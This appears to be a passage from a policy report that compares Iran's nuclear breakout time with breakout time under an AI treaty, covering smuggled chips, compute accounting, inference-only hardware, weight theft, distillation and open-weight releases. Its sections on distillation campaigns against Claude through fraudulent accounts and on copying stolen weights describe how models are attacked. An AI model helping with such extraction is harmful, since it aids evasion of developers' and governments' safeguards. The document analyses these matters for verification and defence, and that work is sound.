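In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it cannot locate or verify 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or a further 8,599.6 kg at lower enrichment, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it. These figures are nearly a year and a half out of date, while the agency aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month.

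On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to readmit inspectors, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had argued that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

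Breakout estimates now depend almost entirely on what someone assumes has survived. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran Watch estimated how long a secret plant would need to enrich uranium for five bombs, not counting the time to build the plant:

| Uranium that Iran can still use | Plant with 3,132 centrifuges | Plant with 1,044 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 60% enriched | 15 days | 45 days |
| 5% enriched | 5 months | 1 year 4 months |
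| Natural uranium only | 1 year 4 months | 4 years 2 months |

The longest time is about a hundred times the shortest. Holdren considers a case in between, where Iran recovers a quarter of its 60 percent uranium and 1 percent of its centrifuges. Iran could then make enough weapons-grade material for three bombs in four and a half months.

US intelligence agencies give a narrower range, but their estimates include the time needed to build the bomb. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reports that before the June 2025 strikes they estimated Iran would need three to six months, and afterwards nine months to a year. In May 2026, after two months of renewed war, their estimate had not changed. Some of Reuters' sources attribute this partly to the new campaign's focus on conventional military targets.

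The strikes on Iran probably lengthened its breakout time, but they also ended the inspections that let outsiders estimate it with confidence. The breakout condition assumes that a response ends the violation, but this response also left inspectors less able to detect the next one. Sabotage of data centers, which some AI proposals rely on as a deterrent, could have the same effect if the country under attack then expelled its inspectors.

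### Counting smuggled chips

Inspectors have never had an international inventory of AI chips to check, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and news reports to estimate how many had reached China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025.

The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's data centers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Comparing imports with inventory, as in nuclear material accountancy, leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for but does not show where they went. Epoch AI says it is possible that none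 of them reached China.

To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had detected between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 percent. It chose the median partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. A separate method, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two results are reassuringly close, though both use some of the same cases and depend on guesses about unseen trade.

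If one violator held all these chips, ran them at 40 percent utilisation and made no improvements to its methods, its breakout times would be:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Time to 5 × 10^27 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 16 months | 7 weeks |
| 660,000 | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 1.6 million | 3 months | 9 days |

With the larger target, members of an agreement who needed six months to detect and stop a violation would have ten months to spare at the low end of the range but would act too late at the high end. This uncertainty is considerable, but it is much smaller than the hundredfold range for Iran. Iran Watch lists scenarios while Epoch AI gives a statistical interval, but the comparison still suggests that uranium should not be treated as easy to count once inspectors have lost access.

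The smugglers only had to evade export controls, not a treaty. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and dealers look for customers openly enough that Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors. If the Chinese government had agreed to register every chip, it could use its own customs officers and police to find them. If it wanted to cheat, it could hide chips far better than the dealers have, and it could buy from the same smugglers. The estimated 660,000 smuggled chips went to many buyers, so the figure is evidence of how many chips can get past enforcement, not of the size of any secret project. It is still more than the 500,000 chips in Plan A's covert project.

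A violator would need only a small part of the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is roughly 3 percent of the global total, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A registry that located 99.5 percent of them could still miss all 100,000 that a violator would need in the base case.

### Accounting for declared chips

Even if a registry listed every chip, a country could still use those chips to break an agreement. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. If China openly abandoned an agreement and used all of them for one training run, the formula gives less than two and a half months to reach 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is a lower bound for this target and these assumptions, because chips spread across so many places could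 not work together efficiently.

The Iran deal addressed the same problem by cutting the centrifuges available for enrichment by almost three-quarters. The same proportional cut in AI chips would extend China's breakout time to about nine months. But Iran could give up centrifuges without losing electricity, because Russia supplied its reactor fuel. A cut that large in a country's AI chips would shut down services that people and companies use every day.

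An agreement that leaves the chips in use has to account for their work as well. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm that the declared work is what the operator claims, that it explains all the use of known data centers, and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. For known data centers, they describe "compute accounting", in which inspectors rerun parts of the declared work to check it, then compare the declared total with the amount of work the chips did, as estimated from measurements such as power use.

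Compute accounting resembles material accountancy, but interruptions damage it more. If Iran let inspectors back in and showed them its uranium, they could resolve much of the uncertainty by weighing it and measuring its enrichment. Inspectors returning to a data center after five months, which is longer than the base-case breakout time, could count the chips, but without reliable records they could not reconstruct what the chips had computed.

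### Whether governments can withhold the chips

AI Frontiers' main objection to nuclear-style controls concerns excludability, the extent to which someone can keep others from getting a resource. It argues that nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of countries can withhold, while AI has no equivalent input. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them in bulk, China could eventually make its own, and better methods may reduce the number a developer needs.

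Supporters of compute controls disagree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws on work by Sastry and colleagues for the view that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that data and algorithms are not. Klyman and Piliero, who reject most of the nuclear analogy, also accept that governments can limit who gets enough chips to train the most advanced models.

On present evidence, chips are easier to withhold than centrifuges. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Centrifuge technology has spread much further. Two of Iran's advanced models derive from a Pakistani design, and Iran Watch's figures imply that Iran built more than 13,000 advanced machines between February 2021 and May 2025, despite sanctions. China has far greater resources than Iran, yet its companies were buying smuggled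 Nvidia chips in 2025.

AI Frontiers also overstates how much nuclear control depends on scarce raw materials. Natural uranium is fairly common, and Iran mines its own. Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult and governments watch the plants that do it.

Large data centers are also easier to find than enrichment plants. Iran Watch estimates that a secret plant with about 3,000 centrifuges would cover the area of two hockey rinks. Holdren's modern plant, which could supply a large reactor or 15 to 30 bombs a year, draws about 2 megawatts. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about 35 times as much as the plant. Infrared imaging can detect the heat from a site that size, but heat and power use don't show whether the site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of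 AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. A violator could also divide its chips among smaller buildings, though this would slow the work somewhat.

AI Frontiers argues more convincingly that these advantages may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that the period in which a few companies control chip production is ending. But AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can give a country a window before competitors catch up. An agreement based on breakout time needs only such a window, provided that it is longer than the time needed for detection and response and that somebody keeps checking its length. The objection is therefore stronger against a permanent ban on the spread of AI than against a breakout calculation that governments update regularly.

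AI Frontiers also argues that if openly available models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, governments will have less reason to stockpile advanced chips, and controlling those chips will prevent less harm. This is a good reason not to expect chip controls to stop ordinary misuse. The argument is weaker when the prohibited capability is well beyond any existing model, because a violator would still have to train a new model.

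### Hardware that could only run models

Inference-only chips could run trained models but could not help train them on a large scale. This limit would indicate what a chip can be used for, somewhat as enrichment level does for uranium. An agreement could then allow many of these chips with light inspection and require close monitoring of other chips, much as inspectors worry less about reactor fuel than about highly enriched uranium.

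The idea relies on a difference between running a model and training one. To run a model, a chip only has to read its weights, whereas training repeatedly changes the weights and shares the changes among many chips. A manufacturer could permanently fix one approved model's weights in the circuits, or build a chip that accepts only weights carrying an inspector's digital signature. It could also limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a large group could not train a model together efficiently.

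Reinforcement learning would make the limit on data exchange less effective. Chips with slow connections could still generate attempts at training tasks for a cluster elsewhere to learn from, as long as the violator kept loading the latest weights onto them. Requiring chips to run only signed weights would prevent this, because the forbidden model's weights would have no valid signature. But a chip restricted to approved models could still produce text for training a forbidden one.

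Chipmakers already sell processors designed mainly for inference, but they design them for speed and low cost. A treaty would need chips with a restriction that a government with skilled engineers could not remove, and none appear to be ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty, including limits enforced by the hardware itself, are the least developed. It cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes.

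The extra circuitry can be small. In one design, 10,000 security blocks on each chip would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. The harder problems are protecting the restriction from tampering and getting enough of the new chips into use. Leading manufacturers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, a related feature that counts a chip's operations, and then another four years to deploy it widely enough.

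In the meantime, the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would still be able to train models. Baker and colleagues propose attaching monitoring devices to existing chips, for instance to intercept the data that passes between them. Inspectors could then tell from the chips' behavior what they were being used for, but the devices would not restrict what the chips could do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends that governments aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as IAEA seals do, since no device can withstand every attack. Inspectors could not work out from a broken seal what a chip had trained, but they would know which data center to visit first.

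## Copying: why trained models cannot be counted like uranium

Inspectors with a complete register of AI chips would still not know who holds a dangerous model. If a party copies a model's weights instead of training its own, the number of chips it owns does not indicate how close it is to having a dangerous model. Breakout-time calculations for uranium do not have to account for copying, because nobody can copy uranium.

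### What a theft leaves behind

Material accountancy rests on a balance that inspectors can check at any plant:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives and ships nothing, and ends with 75 kg, then 25 kg is missing, and a thief can have at most that much. Theft would not increase the world's stock, and each further bomb would still require new material and the separative work to enrich it.

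Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be stolen without leaving the owner with any less, because the thief takes an identical copy. An audit of the owner's servers would find everything in place. Access logs might show that somebody copied the file, but an intruder skilled enough to reach the weights may also be able to alter the logs.

Uranium and trained models differ just as sharply in how long it takes to make more. In 2015, Iran's 9,000 centrifuges would have needed seven months to produce one significant quantity of uranium and about six years to produce ten. The violator in the base case needs 4.8 months to train its model and less than a day to make nine more copies.

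The copying time follows from the size of the file. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so over a connection of one gigabit per second the transfer takes

(8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^9 bits per second) = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has on the order of a trillion parameters, according to data from Epoch AI. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which can be transferred over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the transfer takes twice as long. A thief with physical access could also carry a terabyte out on a portable drive.

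The base-case violator had to supply all the compute for training, which took about 3,500 hours. A thief can copy a trained model in 2.2 hours, however few chips the thief has. The thief must first plan the operation and break in, which might take a weekend or two years, and nobody can work out that time from a count of chips.

A state that bought or stole finished bomb material would skip enrichment too, so the Iran estimates also assumed that nobody would supply it. But a supplier would have to give up the uranium and move it. Klyman and Piliero point out that other governments can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel or centrifuges crossing a border.

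### Stolen weights

No theft of a leading model's weights appears to have become public, but there is a well-documented case of someone stealing files about AI technology from a developer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how the engineer, Ding, uploaded more than two thousand pages of Google's AI trade secrets to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, nearly two years after the uploads began.

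A terabyte is far more data than two thousand pages, so the owner is more likely to notice the theft while it is happening. Afterwards, the owner is less likely to notice than if uranium had been stolen, because copying leaves the original in place. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since a competent thief would leave no public record.

### Distillation

A developer can also acquire a model's abilities by distillation, training its own model on the other's answers without access to its weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges,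 and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic sent a letter to two US senators in June 2026 attributing 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, over about six weeks, to people linked to Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* says this was more than the three earlier campaigns combined.

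In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and believe it gives them "significantly shorter AI development timelines". They also allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

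These accusations come from competitors and their government, and Anthropic uses them to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The agencies' advisory also contains at least one error. It dates DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek used.

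There is still fairly good evidence that large campaigns took place. Anthropic traced accounts to particular researchers, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, which Computer Weekly quotes in *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. It is less clear how much the campaigns improved the companies' models.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give a rough idea of how much distillation might save. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index after an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August with about eleven times as much compute, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, progress between the two releases explains a factor of about three. That leaves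 a factor of nearly four for distillation and everything else, including errors in the estimates and training aimed at the benchmarks. If distillation explained all of that remaining factor, and worked as well for the base-case violator, breakout time would fall from 4.8 months to a little over five weeks.

Distillation is easier to detect than theft because the violator has to keep sending questions to the owner's servers. Anthropic wrote to the senators five days after the campaign it attributed to Alibaba ended, which is very fast by the standards of nuclear inspection. Stopping a campaign is harder. Anthropic describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a separate case in which the operator of a platform for biology researchers regained access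 within days of a ban. Even after a successful ban, the violator keeps the answers it has already collected.

As long as everyone else keeps to an agreement, distillation can make a violator's model only about as capable as the best permitted model that outsiders can use.

### Open release

Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so nobody has to steal them. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

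The real lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. The newsletter Interconnects adds that models in these comparisons run in simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

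Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities, the most relevant figure for dangerous abilities, at six to seven months in October 2026. That is at the short end of the estimate made in May by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who judged that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks after his estimate, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not show that it had caught up in cyberattacks.

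GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the leading open model in Epoch AI's cyber comparison. It could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical in September 2026. If open models' lag behind the leading models stays the same, and someone chooses to publish the weights, then from around March 2027 anyone will be able to download a model with cyber scores like Astra's.

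An open release shortens breakout time for every party. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and anyone can continue its training to the base-case target of 5 × 10^26. Everyone then needs only another 1 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of what training from scratch would take.

| H100-equivalents held | Breakout time before the release | Breakout time after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 9.5 months |
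| 100,000 (base case) | 4.8 months | 29 days |
| 500,000 (Plan A's covert project) | 29 days | 6 days |

If Iran had built a second plant with another 9,000 centrifuges in 2015, it would have halved its own breakout time and left every other country's unchanged. An AI agreement has to account for parties that nobody was watching, such as the one with 10,000 chips, whose breakout time falls by more than three years even though it does nothing.

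The release in this example is much larger than Kimi K2.5, whose training compute is about 1 percent of the base-case target. By that measure, starting from Kimi would save the base-case violator less than two days. But this understates the saving, because Kimi scored nearly as well as GPT-5, which was trained with eleven times the compute. If Kimi were counted at GPT-5's training compute, the saving would be nearly three weeks.

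Publishing a method has a weaker effect than copying a trained model. If a new technique halves the compute needed to train a dangerous model, it halves every party's breakout time, but each party still has to do the training.

Nuclear knowledge also spreads by copying. Pakistan kept its centrifuge design when Iran obtained it. Leaked bomb designs could shorten many countries' breakout times, by a factor of about three on the NRDC's estimates. But each country would still have to make its own highly enriched uranium, and more for each additional bomb. Published model weights have no nuclear counterpart, because anyone who downloads them has the finished product.

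### Dilution and deletion

A state can give up enriched uranium in ways that inspectors can check. It can ship the material abroad while inspectors weigh what leaves, as Iran did in 2015, or dilute it with natural uranium. Diluting 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent down to 3.67 percent produces about 840 kg of reactor-grade material. Inspectors can sample the mixture to confirm that it can't be used in a bomb. The 5,060 centrifuges that the Iran agreement allowed would need about four months to recover the original 27.8 kg.

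The AI equivalent would be to delete the weights. Inspectors could watch an operator erase a disk and confirm that it is empty, but no inspection could show that no other copy exists. Another copy would be a terabyte of data that might be in a drawer, in another country or in a rented cloud account under someone else's name. With one surviving copy, the violator could reverse the deletion in 2.2 hours and then make as many more copies as it likes.

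Production records do not help inspectors count models either. Inspectors can use the number of centrifuges Iran ran, and how long it ran them, to estimate the most uranium it could have enriched, and compare that with what it declares. Records of a training run would show that a model once existed, but inspectors could not use them to estimate the maximum number of copies.

Encryption could make deletion easier to trust. A developer could keep the weights encrypted from the start and lock the keys inside the chips that run the model. Destroying the keys would then make every encrypted copy useless. Inspectors would still have to establish that nobody had saved an unencrypted copy or extracted a key, which would be hard for any model trained before they arrived.

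The September 2026 proposal modelled on the Iran agreement would have governments destroy the weights of some of the strongest systems, and copying is a serious difficulty for it. A company that complied would fall back on the best open model, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that secretly kept a copy would have a breakout time close to zero, and inspectors who found empty disks at both companies could not tell which one had kept it.

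### How far guards and chips help

Supporters of an agreement can point out that the weights of the best closed models are stored in relatively few places. Customers send questions to a company's servers and get answers without receiving the weights, so the company can guard the file closely. Because the file is large, the company can also slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold it. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte over the network would take three months. That limit would still allow about 30,000 tokens of answers a second, though a busy service would need more. The delay would give the owner time to notice a theft, much as slow centrifuges give inspectors time to notice enrichment.

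Guarding a model's weights is probably the best protection available against outsiders. It does not prevent distillation, which uses the same answers that customers pay for, and it cannot help once a developer has published the weights. It also fails when the violator is the developer or the government that controls the building, which are the parties an international agreement is mainly meant to restrain.

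A thief also needs chips to run a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice 16, since servers usually hold eight. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. If the model uses all its weights for every token, those 16 chips could produce roughly 3,000 tokens a second at 40 percent utilisation, compared with 20 million for the base-case violator's 100,000 chips. A shortage of chips would therefore stop a thief from running thousands of copies as AI researchers, but not from using one copy to plan a cyberattack.

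Anthropic argues that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips, but this is truer of some stages than others. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba yielded 1,000 tokens, training a trillion-parameter model on all of them would take about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or five days on 1,000 H100s. Most of the compute goes into training the underlying model and into reinforcement learning. A distiller can avoid training the underlying model by starting from an open one.

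Companies with far more compute stay ahead, but not by much. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

Finally, if every party has complied, there is no prohibited model to steal. A thief gets only a permitted one and must do the remaining training with its own chips. This protection is greater when permitted models are further from the dangerous level. In the table above, a violator with 100,000 chips that starts four-fifths of the way to the target still needs 29 days, but that is much less than the three months Heinonen allowed for detecting concealed enrichment in Iran. The protection disappears if someone kept a prohibited model from before the agreement, or if one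 violator trains a new one. Everyone else's breakout time then depends partly on how well that party guards the model file.

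## What a violator gains by reaching the target

The breakout condition counts only the time before a violator reaches the target. That makes sense if reaching the target makes a later response futile or too dangerous. There is a good case that a first nuclear bomb does this. Whether a new AI model does depends on what it can do and how good everyone else's models are by then.

### Why the count ends at one bomb's worth

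Henderson's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (2021) notes that analysts generally consider breakout complete once a state has enough fissile material for one device, even though it does not yet have a bomb. They stop there partly because the remaining work is easier to hide. Enrichment takes a hall full of centrifuges, whereas Iran could begin assembling a weapon in small, nondescript buildings, according to *Steps to Weaponization*, from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Once Iran had moved its enriched uranium deep underground, it might finish undisturbed unless the United States and its allies had very precise intelligence. A research institute quoted in IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* thought that outsiders might not detect this stage until Iran tested a device.

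The Institute for Science and International Security's *Response to Bulletin Iran article* is more hopeful. The institute, which studies nuclear proliferation, estimated that Iran could build a crude weapon about six months after deciding to, but expected inspectors to notice within a few weeks at worst once Iran diverted uranium from a monitored site. Quick detection helps less if Iran diverts the uranium late. FDD warns that Iran might move its weapons-grade uranium only two months before finishing the bombs. If inspectors took three weeks to notice, other governments would have five or six weeks to find the material and act.

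The other reason for stopping at one bomb's worth is deterrence, since a government with even one bomb might use it to retaliate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) disputes that one bomb's worth of material achieves much. It argues that Iran would have to test a device before anyone believed in it, and that the test would use up the material, leaving Iran without a deterrent after it had announced its intentions to the world.

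The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Timetable* (2020) likewise considered a dash to a single bomb impractical, because others would probably detect it and retaliate before it succeeded. It estimated that Iran's 6,104 working IR-1 centrifuges would need at least 2.3 months to make the material for one bomb and at least three and a half years for five. The estimate for five is about 18 times as long because Iran had enough enriched uranium for roughly one bomb and would have had to start from natural uranium for the other four.

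Measuring breakout time to one bomb's worth of material is therefore cautious. FPRI gives a good reason for a would-be violator to wait until it can make several bombs. That argument is less reassuring to a government deciding whether to attack, because the government could not be sure that a first bomb would fail or that there was no second. A test is not always necessary either, since the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design.

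### From material to a usable weapon

Uranium leaves the centrifuges as a gas. As Lincy and Milhollin explain, a state then has to convert it to metal, and cast and machine the metal into components. It also needs high explosives and a firing circuit, and has to make sure all the parts work together. If the weapon is meant for a missile, it must also be sturdy and small enough to fit.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) makes clear that the one-year minimum in the Iran agreement did not cover the steps needed to turn fissile material into a weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes elsewhere that US estimates of how long Iran would need to develop a weapon include those steps, up to a device ready for an explosive test. Two official figures for Iran can therefore differ by months even when they are based on the same assumptions about its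 centrifuges.

Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, discusses nuclear latency, which is how long a state would take to develop a nuclear weapon from its present level of technology if it chose to. Breakout time, as the Iran negotiators used it, covers only part of that time. Sagan reviews two studies that estimated all of it, one published by Albert Wohlstetter's team in 1977 and the other by Robert Harney and his colleagues in 2006.

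| Who made the estimate | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Watch | Enough enriched uranium | Working weapon | At least several months |
| Wohlstetter's team | Fissile material and advanced industry | First bomb, including a test | 1 year |
| Wohlstetter's team | Reactor, but no separated material | First bomb | 4 years |
| Wohlstetter's team | No nuclear industry | First bomb | 6 years or more |
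| Harney and colleagues | Prototype enrichment plant | First bomb | About 4 years |
| Harney and colleagues, crash programme | 120 tonnes of uranium concentrate | Six bombs | 5 years |
| Harney and colleagues, normal pace | 120 tonnes of uranium concentrate | Six bombs | 6.5 years |

Both studies relied on American experience, which Sagan thinks could mislead in either direction. A new nuclear state might be less competent than the United States, but it might also care less about safety and reliability. Harney's schedule allows 24 weeks to verify how fast a gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium at the other, and 40 weeks to finalise the design. A government that would accept a crude bomb, or had bought a proven design, could skip much of this work.

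A breakout estimate depends as much on its end point as on its starting point. Outside observers often say that Japan could build a nuclear weapon in six months to a year, but an internal Japanese government study reportedly arrived at three to five years because it included a breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. Opinions about Iran have varied nearly as widely. Henderson reports that some people thought it would need two years to assemble a bomb, while others assumed it had already done most of the work.

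Sagan concludes that any general measure of nuclear latency is likely to be a "chimera", since states that start from the same technology will take different lengths of time to build a bomb. Politics is one reason. In the 1960s Egypt's president, Nasser, gave his nuclear programme little money, partly because its head was an ally of his main rival.

Sagan also criticizes researchers who measured nuclear latency by whatever was easy to count, such as steel output or car factories. One data set for 2001 implied that Trinidad and Tobago was closer to a bomb than North Korea, which tested one in 2006. Breakout calculations avoid that mistake by counting fissile material.

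A country can work on the weapon while it is still enriching uranium, so the total time to a bomb may be shorter than breakout time plus weapon-making time. In the seven-month case from 2015, six months of weapon work done after enrichment would bring the total to 13 months. If Iran did most of that work in secret while the centrifuges ran, the total would be seven months plus the final steps.

### What corresponds to the first bomb

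In the AI base case, the breakout count ends after 4.8 months, when the training run finishes. How soon the model is useful after that depends on what the violator wants to do. A violator could begin a cyberattack almost at once, using the 16 or so chips needed to run a single copy. To make a pathogen, it would need a laboratory and weeks of skilled work, which most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed to complete with or without AI. To get far ahead in AI research, it would probably have to run thousands of copies for months.

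The argument that a violator can hide the remaining work after reaching the target applies only partly to AI. A state with enough enriched uranium for a bomb can leave its large enrichment plant and finish the weapon in a workshop, but a violator that wants to run thousands of AI researchers still needs a large data center, although its chips may now look as if they are serving ordinary customers.

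AI Frontiers argues that the strategic comparison also fails. Even the oldest and least sophisticated nuclear weapon transforms a state's international position, so what matters is whether a state has the bomb at all. The value of aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity depends instead on how good they are and how well a country uses them. AI Frontiers places AI in this group and argues that a country that gets a slightly better model becomes only slightly stronger.

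The contrast is right in general but overstated on the nuclear side. If FPRI and the Wisconsin Project are right, a state's position improves in several stages, from material to a tested device to a small, deliverable arsenal. But there are still only a few stages, and each is a much bigger change than gaining a few more points on an AI benchmark.

An AI Frontiers article allows one exception, superintelligence, which might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage and so be more like the bomb. But the article calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Two lesser abilities might also come close to a step change.

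The first is automating AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, warns that if capabilities rise steeply enough, a small initial lead can quickly become overwhelming. Suppose one project is three months ahead of another. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, the leader's methods are about 1.8 times as efficient as the follower's. If automated research raised the pace to tenfold a month, the same three-month lead would make them 1,000 times as efficient.

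Nobody has observed a pace like that, and Cunningham and colleagues did not think AI progress had become self-sustaining. Even if it did become so, the violator would gain little on the day its model finished training. Its advantage would come from the research that followed, growing quickly but continuously, and others could still interrupt that research.

Help with making a pathogen is different because the outcome, a working virus or a failure, is closer to all or nothing. A better model still raises the chance of success by degrees. AI Frontiers considers it uncertain whether such risks are real, and compares AI to other things that help countries acquire weapons, such as having more physics PhDs. That comparison is fair for a government, which can already hire virologists, but not for a small group that can't hire anyone. Small groups may therefore come closest to making a sudden gain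 when they reach the target, yet nobody is calculating their breakout time.

### An advantage over whom?

A first bomb deters attack even if the attacker has thousands. The value of an AI model depends much more on which models the owner's rivals have. A model that would have been decisive in 2026 may be useless against opponents who run a better one.

Suppose an agreement lets lawful developers train models with up to 10^26 FLOP, and that the base-case violator ignores the limit and keeps training on its 100,000 chips. Everyone uses the same methods, and lawful developers always train up to the limit. The table compares a fixed limit with one that rises tenfold a year.

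| Time since the violation began | Violator's training compute | Compared with a fixed limit | Compared with a rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 times as much | Twice as much |
| 1 year | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 13 times as much | 1.3 times as much |
| 2 years | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 25 times as much | A quarter as much |
| 3 years | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 38 times as much | One twenty-sixth as much |

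The breakout time is 4.8 months whether the limit is fixed or rising. The violator's lead keeps growing under the fixed limit, but lawful developers overtake it after about 14 months under the rising one. On Plan A's numbers, lawful developers would have enough chips to do this, since 100 million H100-equivalents could train a model with 10^29 FLOP, the limit after three years, in about a month.

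Plan A relies on this effect. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. The resulting models are available to everyone. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for Plan A, write that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects.

From the mid-2030s, Plan A limits lawful models to about the level of the best human experts while researchers work on making more powerful ones safe. The limit stays fixed during this pause, so a covert project can catch up. This causes no trouble in the scenario because the covert project is still years short of superintelligence when the pause ends around 2040, but a longer pause would give it more time.

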